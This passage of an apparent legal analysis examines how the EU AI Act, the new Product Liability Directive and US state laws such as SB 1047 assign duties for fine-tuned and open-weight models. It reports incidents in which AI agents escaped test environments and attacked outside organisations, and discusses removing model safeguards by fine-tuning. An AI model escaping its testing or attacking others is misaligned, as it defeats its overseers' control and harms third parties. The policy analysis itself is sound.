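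The substitute figures can be much stricter than the real test. An adapter that spent 10^25 FLOP on the developer's model would be below the threshold if it knew the original model's training compute and above it if it did not. A developer that keeps its compute secret could therefore turn some of its larger customers into providers. The risk is smaller with published weights, because an adapter can estimate the original compute from the model's architecture and a guess at the amount of training data. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

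The annex to the guidelines explains what to count when estimating a model's total compute. If the company generates private synthetic training data, it must include the compute spent on samples it threw away. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. Someone can merge two published models by averaging their weights in a few minutes on an ordinary computer, but the annex includes the compute used to train those weights. If this also applies when deciding who is a provider, a person could cross the one-third threshold without doing any training.

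### Who answers for removing the safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that the person who does it will almost never meet the one-third test. But the test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model could greatly increase the risk, so the Commission could argue that the person who did it had become a provider.

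The guidelines leave room for this argument because they say that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. But they don't expressly allow exceptions to the one-third figure, as they do to the 10^23 figure that helps define a general-purpose model. The European Commission's FAQ page about the guidelines is stricter, saying that adapters become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third. Companies will have relied on that, and the Commission will probably apply the test that way in ordinary cases.

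If so, the developer is the only provider, and what matters is how well it prepared. The Commission places duties on those who make large changes to a model because, it says, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those changes will alter the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee and allow for smaller changes. It is easy to foresee that people will remove safeguards, since CBS News found thousands of such "abliterated" models on one website. A developer that tested the model only with its safeguards intact before publishing the weights would struggle to claim that it had assessed the risks.

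A developer that tested whether its safeguards could be removed, and had good reasons to publish anyway, may have met its obligations. Somebody could then remove the safeguards without anyone having broken the rules for general-purpose models. That person would still be subject to the high-risk rules if they sold a hospital tool, and to criminal law if they committed a crime with the model. Someone who uploads the altered weights as a hobby might not be a provider under any test, because placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity.

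### Is compute a good measure?

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Its main argument is that companies can estimate compute fairly easily, and that one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data used to train it. As a rough formula,

compute ≈ constant × number of parameters × number of training examples.

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so if the adapter trains the whole model in the usual way, the ratio of its compute to the developer's depends only on how much data each used. In effect, the adapter exceeds the one-third threshold if it used more than a third as many training examples as the developer did.

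This is why the Commission chose a relative threshold. Training on the same hospital records takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed FLOP threshold would be stricter for people who adapt large models, even when they do the same work. It is also why the test is so bad at detecting danger. The ten harmful examples in the experiment Gomes cites would be a negligible fraction of any large model's training data.

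Because the threshold grows with the original model's training compute, an adapter could use 3.9×10^25 FLOP to modify the developer's model without becoming a provider. A company that used that much to train a new model from scratch would be at nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

Hacker and Holweg have proposed looking at the kind of change instead. Under their proposal, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes it, heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking would be substantial changes, while writing instructions for a model, connecting it to a document library or making minor adjustments by fine-tuning would not. This would cover people who remove safeguards on purpose. But the adapter in the example could no longer rely on the number of FLOP and would have to decide whether its fine-tuning was minor. And because fine-tuning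 can weaken safeguards by accident, as Tse and colleagues warn, a test based on effects would require small firms to run safety evaluations to find out whether the law applied to them.

Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company using a high-risk system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning, so that it could deny having substantially modified the system even if the effect were the same. The one-third threshold is so high that few companies adapting a model need to try to stay under it. However, several companies could each add a fifth of the original compute to the same model in turn, and the guidelines do not specify whether to add their contributions together.

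Another approach is to make developers police the companies that adapt their models. The options in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) include requiring the developer to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, and to refuse access to anyone who has previously modified a model in breach of their obligations. This might work for fine-tuning services that a developer runs on its own machines, but it cannot work for published weights, because companies no longer need the developer's permission to modify the model.

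The one-third test makes more sense as a rule about documentation. A company that modifies a model using a third of the original training compute has probably added a lot of new training data. Somebody has to document that data, and the original developer cannot describe it or check its copyright status. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says the test is mainly for the future. It is also looking for other measures, especially for smaller companies, and may use capability benchmarks to help decide which models are general-purpose.

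### What an adapter over the line owes

Summaries of the guidelines differ on whether someone who adapts a model and becomes a provider is responsible for the whole model or only for their own changes. The answer depends on whether the original model has systemic risk.

Suppose a bigger adapter uses 5×10^25 FLOP to modify the developer's model, which exceeds the one-third threshold. Under section 3.2.1 of the guidelines, its Article 53 duties cover only the modification. It has to document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. It may also need to appoint an EU representative.

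Section 3.2.2 covers modifications of models with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, and the adapter must comply with the obligations for providers of such models. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification. This reading is more practical, because nobody can test a fine-tune separately from the underlying model.

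The FAQ page probably explains some of the confusion. It says the Commission limits the obligations for significant modifications to documenting the changes and the new data, and it doesn't mention systemic risk. An adapter could also cite recital 109 of the Act, which says in general terms that a modifier's obligations should be limited to the modification. But the Commission quotes that recital only when discussing Article 53, and in explaining the test it says that a big enough change justifies imposing the Article 55 duties on the adapter. An adapter that relied on the FAQ alone would be taking a considerable risk.

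An adapter can also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk. If it adds 3×10^24 FLOP to a model trained on 8×10^24, it has used more than a third of the original compute and becomes a provider. The total, 1.1×10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold for systemic risk.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from writing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for companies that build on the model, and from appointing an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

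To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission expects the usage information to include the model's capabilities and limitations, so even an exempt developer has to tell people who adapt the model something about its weaknesses. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Licences that allow only research, or that require large companies to buy separate permission, do not qualify. Developers can include safety restrictions that are proportionate and do not discriminate.

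The Commission generally treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment, which would end the open-source exemption. This could discourage developers from asking for downloaders' names and email addresses, although they need these to warn downloaders about faults. There is an exception for data used strictly for the security of the model and without commercial gain, which seems to cover a contact list used only for security warnings.

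The exemption does not help the developer in the example, because models with systemic risk do not qualify for it. The developer has to prepare the full documentation and make it available to companies like the adapter, even if its licence allows everything. The documentation is useful to the adapter, which has no right to the cooperation that Article 25 requires from the first provider of a high-risk system. If the developer fails to provide it, the adapter can complain to the AI Office, which has set up a reporting channel for this purpose, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

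### When the developer excludes the EU

A developer can avoid being the provider in the EU by clearly ruling out the distribution and use of its model there. Suppose it releases the model in the United States under a licence that prohibits use in the EU, and the adapter ignores this and sells its tool to a hospital in Spain. According to section 3.1.3 of the guidelines, the adapter is then the provider of both the model and the tool.

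The one-third test does not help the adapter, because the adapter becomes the provider by bringing the model into the EU, not by changing it. A firm that used 10^21 FLOP to adapt a model trained with 1.2×10^26 would have all the provider's duties for that model, including the systemic-risk duties. It would have to document training that it did not carry out and publish a summary of data it has never seen. The hospital would be in the same position if it downloaded the weights and built its own tool.

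Without the exclusion, the developer would be the provider even though it had supplied the model only in America, because the Commission wants someone to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU. The developer can use one sentence in the licence to pass that responsibility to a company that may be unable to fulfil it. The exclusion must be "clear and unequivocal", but the guidelines don't require the developer to block downloads from Europe. A company adapting the model therefore has a strong reason to read the licence before starting.

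### The Code of Practice and published weights

Providers can show that they comply with the model rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code and may consider this when setting fines. Other providers have to show compliance another way and can expect more questions from it.

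The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that their assessment of a model should include any software they can reasonably foresee others building it into. Developers who publish weights have to do most of this assessment before release, when they can still decide not to publish.

Signatories also commit to protecting their models against theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. One company's release can therefore end another company's commitment under the Code to protect a weaker, unpublished model, which may then be easier to steal.

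### Can the Commission recall a public model?

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can request risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may talk to the provider before the Commission makes any request.

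In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside organisations, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a recall as the Act's most severe measure and says the Commission had not previously raised it in connection with specific incidents.

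A recall could work well for a model that runs only on the provider's machines, because the provider can switch it off. With published weights, the provider can do little more than delist the file, tell its cloud partners to stop offering the model, and publish a corrected version. This would reduce the number of new copies, but people who already have the weights would not have to delete them. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to give orders to the hospital or to a site that hosts the file.

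The Act defines recall by what a measure aims to achieve, but the definition covers only AI systems. If the Commission applies the same idea to models, a developer that takes all the steps above has carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies are still running. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It is hard to call a developer negligent for failing to delete files on other people's computers. It would be easier to fine the developer for poor testing before release.

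A recall of published weights could have more effect once the high-risk rules apply, because those rules could require the adapter and the hospital to act on their own tool when they learn of the recall. Until then, the Act does little to make the people running the weights respond.

Regulators can test a model with published weights without the developer's help. The Commission's research centre has been evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure servers, without negotiating special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Politico story. But the Commission could find that a public model is dangerous and still have no way of removing it from circulation.

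### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026, but it had limited staff to do so. Days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. By October, the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

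The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Another covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. A developer of published weights would have little to report about such monitoring. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), though the Commission has not named them.

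In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) noted that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

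The official's view would matter for any model that gets out before its developer releases it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research or development before putting them on the market. If a court reads that exception literally, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without ever having had duties under the model rules. The official's reading closes that gap, at least where the model does damage in the EU, but the definition's wording offers little support for it.

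Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, to begin that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The incidents happened during the companies' own testing, so even if the Commission goes ahead, these cases may not settle a developer's obligations for weights it has chosen to publish.

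## Compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but the injured patient in the invented example would receive none of that money. The patient would claim compensation under the national laws that implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The patient would have a strong claim against the adapter and a less certain one against the developer. The directive normally gives the patient no claim against the hospital, and it gives the rejected job applicant no claim against anyone.

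The directive replaces one from 1985. It keeps strict liability for defective products and now expressly covers software. Some of a company's liability also depends on whether the product is still within the "manufacturer's control", a phrase with an unusually wide legal meaning.

### Which copies the new law covers

The directive covers products that a company first supplies in the EU, or first uses there commercially, after 8 December 2026. Lawmakers originally wrote "after 9 December", which left products released on 9 December outside both the old directive and the new one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) corrected the date.

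The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and it was never clear whether software counted as a product under that directive. If a software tool supplied in November 2026 injures a patient in 2030, the patient could lose simply because the court decides that the tool is not a product.

The directive's start date is hard to apply to files that people keep copying. A developer might upload weights in October 2026 that people download for years afterwards. The old law governs every copy if the model is the product, but the new law governs downloads made after the start date if each download is a separate product. EU product law generally counts each unit of a physical product separately, which would favour people harmed by later copies, but the directive has no rule for counting downloads.

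The adapter's tool is a separate product. If the adapter first supplies it in 2027, the new law governs the claim against the adapter, even if the weights inside date from 2026. It is less clear which law would govern the claim against the developer.

An old product can also come under the new law if someone substantially modifies it. The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that any substantial modification "or update" after the deadline may have this effect. Including every update is probably too broad, because lawmakers treated a substantially modified product as new, but not one that had only received ordinary updates.

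The directive binds governments, which had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Many were far behind. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and Austria had consulted on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

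In a country that has not yet passed a law implementing the directive, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

Northern Ireland must adopt the new rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but the rest of the UK does not have to. The Law Commission, which advises the UK government on law reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

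### Is a file of weights a product?

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) name AI systems as an example and treat their providers as manufacturers. The recitals do not count information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", as a product.

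A weights file is not an AI system and does nothing until another program loads it, so a developer that publishes only weights could try to use this exclusion by calling the file data. The patient could answer that weights, unlike an e-book, determine what a machine does. The recitals also say that software can cause damage "through its execution", which fits a running model well.

The patient seems to have the better argument. Even if a court decided that the weights were not software, they could still be a component of the adapter's tool, because the directive defines a component as any item, including an intangible one, that forms part of a product or connects to it.

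### What "manufacturer's control" means

In ordinary language, the adapter has no control over a tool on the hospital's own servers. In law, it probably does. Under Article 4, a product is within its manufacturer's control in either of these situations:

- The manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
- The manufacturer has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through another company.

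Legal control does not depend on whether the manufacturer can monitor the product or switch it off. The adapter can send the hospital a corrected version, so it probably has legal control of the tool even though only the hospital can install the correction.

A court normally considers whether a product was safe enough when the manufacturer put it on the market. Under Article 7, if the manufacturer kept control of the product after that, the court instead considers whether it was safe enough when that control ended.

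Control also takes away a defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from one of the following and this was within its control:

- software, including updates
- a digital service that the product needs in order to work
- a substantial modification
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

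Finally, control affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced scientific knowledge available during the whole period of control, regardless of what the company knew. If, a year after release, researchers publish a way to detect a fault, a manufacturer that still had control probably loses the defence from then on, while one that gave up control on the day of release keeps it. Governments can restrict this defence, and Eversheds Sutherland notes that Hungary has done so for pharmaceuticals.

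The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary update and did not cannot argue that the defect arose after release. The directive makes an exception when the owner fails to install an update, because installation is then outside the manufacturer's control.

### Is a developer better off letting go?

Suppose two developers release the same model on the same day in 2027. One runs it on its own machines and can update it. The other publishes the weights and, we assume for now, cannot control any copy afterwards.

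| Source of the harm | Developer that can update | Developer that has let go |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the weights at release that experts could have found then | Liable | Liable |
| A fault in the weights at release that experts could find only a year later | Probably liable for harm after that year | Has a defence |
| A danger that appears after release, such as a new disease that the model misjudges | Liable if the model needed a safety update and the developer did not supply it | Has a defence if it proves that the defect probably arose later |
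| A fault in the developer's own later update | Liable | Does not arise |

A developer that can update its model has more liability than one that cannot, but the difference is limited. A model's bad behaviour often comes from its original training, even if nobody notices it for months, and publishing the weights does not protect the developer from claims over faults that experts could have found at release.

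The right to compensation expires 10 years after the company put the product on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, whether or not the company kept control of the product. A substantial modification starts a new period, but an ordinary update does not. Within that limit, the injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

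The assumption that publishing ends control may also be wrong. A developer can post corrected weights on the page where it posted the originals, so it arguably has "the ability to supply" updates to anyone who wants them. On that reading, the developer controls a public model for as long as it stays in business. A narrower reading would require the developer to have a way to reach the person running the copy. The recitals refer to a manufacturer that "retains" the ability, which suggests that the ability can be lost, but they do not explain how.

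The choice between the two readings matters most when a developer finds a fault and does nothing. If the developer posts a correction that the hospital ignores, the allowance for owners who don't install updates may protect the developer under either reading, at least for defects that arose after release.

A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and many open-weight licences expressly let anyone modify the model. If such a licence counts as authorisation, the developer could not avoid liability by proving that someone else's fine-tuning caused the defect.

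The developer would point to a recital under which a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But a licence goes further, because it grants permission. The developer's better argument is that permission to copy and change a file is not approval of any particular change. Otherwise, the developer would be liable for the work of thousands of people it has never heard of. This interpretation seems more sensible, but the text does not rule out treating the licence as consent.

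### Who else can be liable

Article 8 lists the companies that an injured person can sue:

- the manufacturer of the product, including a company that puts its name on someone else's product or builds one for its own use
- the manufacturer of a defective component, if the product's own manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion
- the importer and the EU representative of a manufacturer based outside the EU, or, if there is neither, a company that handles its warehousing and shipping
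- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service
- a distributor that receives a request to identify its supplier or another responsible company in the EU, and fails to do so within a month.

Liability for EU representatives could surprise some small firms, because it covers anyone in the EU whom a manufacturer has authorised in writing to carry out specified tasks. If courts apply that definition to the representatives that the AI Act requires, a firm that handles an American developer's paperwork could owe compensation to people harmed by the developer's product. German lawmakers saw a similar risk for representatives in general and, A&O Shearman reports, asked the government to consider compulsory insurance and an industry-funded compensation scheme.

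Courts decide whether a modification is substantial using the test in the relevant product safety law, which for a high-risk AI system would presumably be the AI Act. If there is no such test, a modification is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

That fallback test does not depend on compute. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with ten training examples and then sells the result could be liable as its manufacturer, despite being far below the one-third compute threshold for general-purpose models. They could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product they had not affected. That defence works for a refurbished washing machine whose original motor is defective, but it is harder to use for a neural network, because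 fine-tuning can change how the whole model behaves.

An organisation that only uses someone else's modified model is not a manufacturer, importer or distributor, so Gomes describes the directive too broadly as imposing liability on "deployers of modified models".

When several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays can pursue the others under national law. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, but a third party's contribution to the harm does not, even if the third party is a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product.

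Companies cannot limit by contract what they owe the victim, and governments cannot cap it. A clause in an open-weight licence that disclaims all liability therefore does not affect the patient's claim. It might still protect the developer if the adapter pays the patient and then claims a share from the developer, because the directive largely leaves claims between companies to national law. One exception lets customers of small software suppliers agree in advance not to seek repayment from them, but the developer in the example, with revenue above $500 million, is far too big to qualify.

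### Models that people give away

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This would normally exempt a university that publishes a model for research and a hobbyist who uploads a version without safeguards. Gomes similarly argues that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

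If a company builds such a model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects, not the person who gave the model away. The injured patient could still recover compensation from whoever adapted the model even if the original weights had come from a university.

It is less clear whether a large company's free release is commercial. A free release can still be commercial, because the directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, and the recitals give sponsoring campaigns as an example. A developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service would have difficulty claiming the exemption. But lawmakers did not say that everything a company does is commercial, and a one-off release by its research team might be exempt.

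The licence must also give everyone the usual open-source freedoms, so one that bans certain users or uses may not qualify.

Asking downloaders for personal data counts against the developer under the Directive, as it does under the AI Act, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. *New German Product Liability Regime* (Kociok, 2026) reports that the German government's draft treated software offered in exchange for personal data the same way.

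### Stolen models

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market. The recitals give the example of someone else causing a product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, which fits the theft of an unreleased model fairly well.

Suppose a thief sells stolen weights to an adapter, which builds them into a hospital tool without knowing where they came from. The adapter is liable to an injured patient for the whole tool, including the stolen component. The developer has a defence, so the adapter could not recover part of the compensation from it as another liable manufacturer. The thief is also liable, but may never be found.

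The defence is harder to apply if the developer already sells access to the model. Software is a product even when customers reach it only through the cloud, so the patient could argue that the developer had already put the model on the market. The developer would reply that it never supplied the stolen copy. This raises the same question as whether each download is a separate product, which the directive does not answer. The developer also has the burden of proof, so if it has published the weights itself, it would have to show that the harmful copy came from the theft and not from its own website.

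The directive does not make a laboratory strictly liable for poor security that allows someone to steal an unreleased model. A victim would need to sue for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

### The injured patient's claim

Suppose the adapter supplied the tool to the hospital in 2027, in a country that has implemented the directive.

The adapter is the manufacturer because it developed the tool. It is also liable for any defective component it built into the tool, so the patient does not need to show whether the fault came from the original weights or from fine-tuning. The patient does have to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and one bad ranking may not be enough. Courts may expect a lot of a tool that decides who sees a doctor first, and they can take into account that a product meant to prevent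 harm failed to do so.

The patient can ask the court to order the adapter to hand over its records. If the adapter refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Even if the adapter cooperates, the patient can benefit from a presumption if a defect is likely and proving the case would be excessively difficult. European Union lawmakers gave having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the presumption easier to obtain there. The adapter can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

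One patient's successful claim may help others. A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective, and copies of the same weights file are identical.

The claim against the developer is more difficult. The patient has to persuade the court that the weights are a product or a component, that the release was commercial, and that the weights themselves were defective. The developer could argue that the defect came from the adapter's design, since the adapter chose to use a general-purpose model for emergency medicine, or it could try to prove that the weights were safe when it published them and that fine-tuning caused the problem. Its licence might weaken the latter argument if the court treats the permission to fine-tune as authorisation. A warning in the model's documentation would not be a complete defence, because a manufacturer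 cannot make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers.

The German act gives the patient a reason to sue both companies. German courts can order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence, so a patient who sues only the adapter could still ask for the developer's test records. But A&O Shearman notes that a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and that the court does not presume a defect if a third party fails to comply. A developer that is a defendant risks that presumption if it refuses.

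Suing both also protects the patient if the adapter cannot pay. Suppose the court values the injury at €3 million and the adapter's assets and insurance come to €1 million. If the developer is also liable, it must pay the remaining €2 million and will probably never recover the adapter's share. If the developer has a defence, the patient receives only €1 million.

The hospital is not liable under the directive because it only used the tool. The hospital would be liable if it had built the tool itself, or had substantially modified it outside the adapter's control and then put it into service. The patient can still sue the hospital for medical negligence under national law.

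If the hospital ignored a warning the developer had posted, the negligence claim against the hospital would be stronger, but the adapter would still owe the same amount for a fault that was there from the start. Only natural persons can claim for their own injuries, so the hospital cannot use the directive to recover its business losses. But an insurer that has paid for the patient's treatment may be able to take over the patient's claim.

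### The rejected job applicant

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A recital adds that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The applicant has lost a job and its salary, which the directive does not cover even if the tool clearly caused the loss. An applicant who developed a diagnosed depression might try to claim for that, but would have to persuade a court that ranking CVs badly makes a tool unsafe, not merely unfair.

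The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with claims like this one. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), which links the decision to a wider rethink about over-regulation.

The proposal would have made fault easier to prove for any type of damage that national law compensates, which can include discrimination, but it would not have created strict liability. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the provider or user refused, the court could have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. If the claimant showed such a breach, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system produced, the court could have presumed the causal link.

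The proposal would have helped the applicant most against the adapter. EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has presented facts that suggest it, so the applicant can sue the hospital without the proposal. The applicant would find it much harder to show that the adapter was careless and that this led to the low ranking. The proposal would have helped less against the developer, because its disclosure rules covered high-risk systems and the developer published only a model.

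### Should liability depend on control?

The main argument for the control test is that a company should pay for harm it could have prevented. A developer that can correct a dangerous model and decides not to has some responsibility for what happens next. A developer that cannot correct the model did nothing wrong after release, and making it insure the public against every new disease or method of attack for ten years would be harsh. The test also reflects how companies now sell software, since many keep changing a product long after the sale.

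The strongest objection to the test is that it rewards companies for giving up the ability to make repairs. A tool that nobody can update is more dangerous than one that receives corrections, yet its manufacturer has more defences. A developer of published weights might avoid keeping a list of users or offering corrected versions, in case a court treated these as signs of control. This incentive is probably weak for most companies, because they remain liable for faults that experts could have found at release, their customers want updates, and other laws may require them to keep a product safe. It could matter more to a developer that is undecided about whether to publish a model or host it.

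Companies have the opposite complaint, that the definition of control is too wide. An adapter that can only email the hospital a new version has nearly the same exposure as a cloud company that can correct every copy overnight. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Law at the Speed of AI*, that strict liability for organisations that deploy AI agents would discourage companies from using them unless there were practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Their paper promotes a legal registration system for AI agents as the solution, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the concern about insurance is reasonable. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030.

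Courts could reduce the legal advantage of giving up control over a product, even if the directive stays the same. They have to consider a product's design when deciding whether it is defective, so a court could find that a hospital tool with no means of receiving corrections was unsafe from the day the adapter supplied it. The adapter could not then claim that the defect arose later. This argument would be harder to make against a developer of open weights, because nobody has shown how to publish a leading model and still be able to correct every copy.

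## Why American state laws on frontier AI bind only developers

American states that regulate the most powerful AI models have focused on preventing disasters rather than compensating people like the injured patient in the invented example. California, New York and Illinois require developers of these models to publish safety information and report certain serious incidents, and state officials can fine large developers that don't. None of the three laws clearly gives the adapter or the hospital any duties, and none requires anyone to switch off a dangerous copy.

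In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers take some responsibility for copies that other people run. The governor vetoed it, and the later laws are narrower.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a "covered model", a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

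It also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of the model, copies combined with other software, and copies that somebody had changed without fine-tuning, for example by adding new tools.

The June 2024 version of the bill counted any copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 FLOP as a derivative, however little the fine-tuning cost. The final text counts such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out fine-tunes that cost $10 million or less, including almost all of those that remove a model's safeguards. This may be a drafting mistake. The bill uses the same $10 million figure to decide when someone who adapts a model becomes a developer, so lawmakers may have meant to include copies whose fine-tuning cost did not exceed it.

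The hospital tool in the example would probably have been a derivative anyway, because it combines a copy of the model with other software. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the adapter's fine-tuning would have cost about $1,000.

Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model or its derivatives. If there was an unreasonable risk that either would cause such harm, the developer could not release the model. These rules applied no matter who would hold the derivatives, so a company planning to publish weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. A developer's safety protocol also had to explain how its tests accounted for fine-tuning and other later changes.

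The duties to protect derivatives from tampering, report incidents affecting them and shut them down applied only to derivatives the developer controlled. Before it started training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. This duty did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer.

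Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP would have become the developer of a new covered model. That compute threshold is a quarter of the compute used to train the original model in the example, compared with a third under the EU guidelines. The original developer would still have had to consider, before release, whether somebody could use its model to create another dangerous one.

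The bill also gave duties to companies operating computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take about 12 days. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company might therefore have had to be able to stop a copy that the developer couldn't reach. This would not have covered the hospital, because it uses far less computing power and runs the tool on its own servers.

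If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $120 million, those maximums would have been $12 million and $36 million. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a developer could not have used its licence to make people who adapted its model pay.

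The patient in the example would not have benefited from any of this, because one injury is not a critical harm.

### The dispute over other people's copies

Some people feared the bill would force developers to build a kill switch into models that people download. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replied that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that the open-source community could "rest easy".

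That answers the worry about shutdown, but the rules on release face a better objection. A developer that publishes weights has to judge, before it knows who will download them, whether any later change could make the model dangerous. Because it cannot take the model back, a cautious developer might decide that the only safe choice is not to publish.

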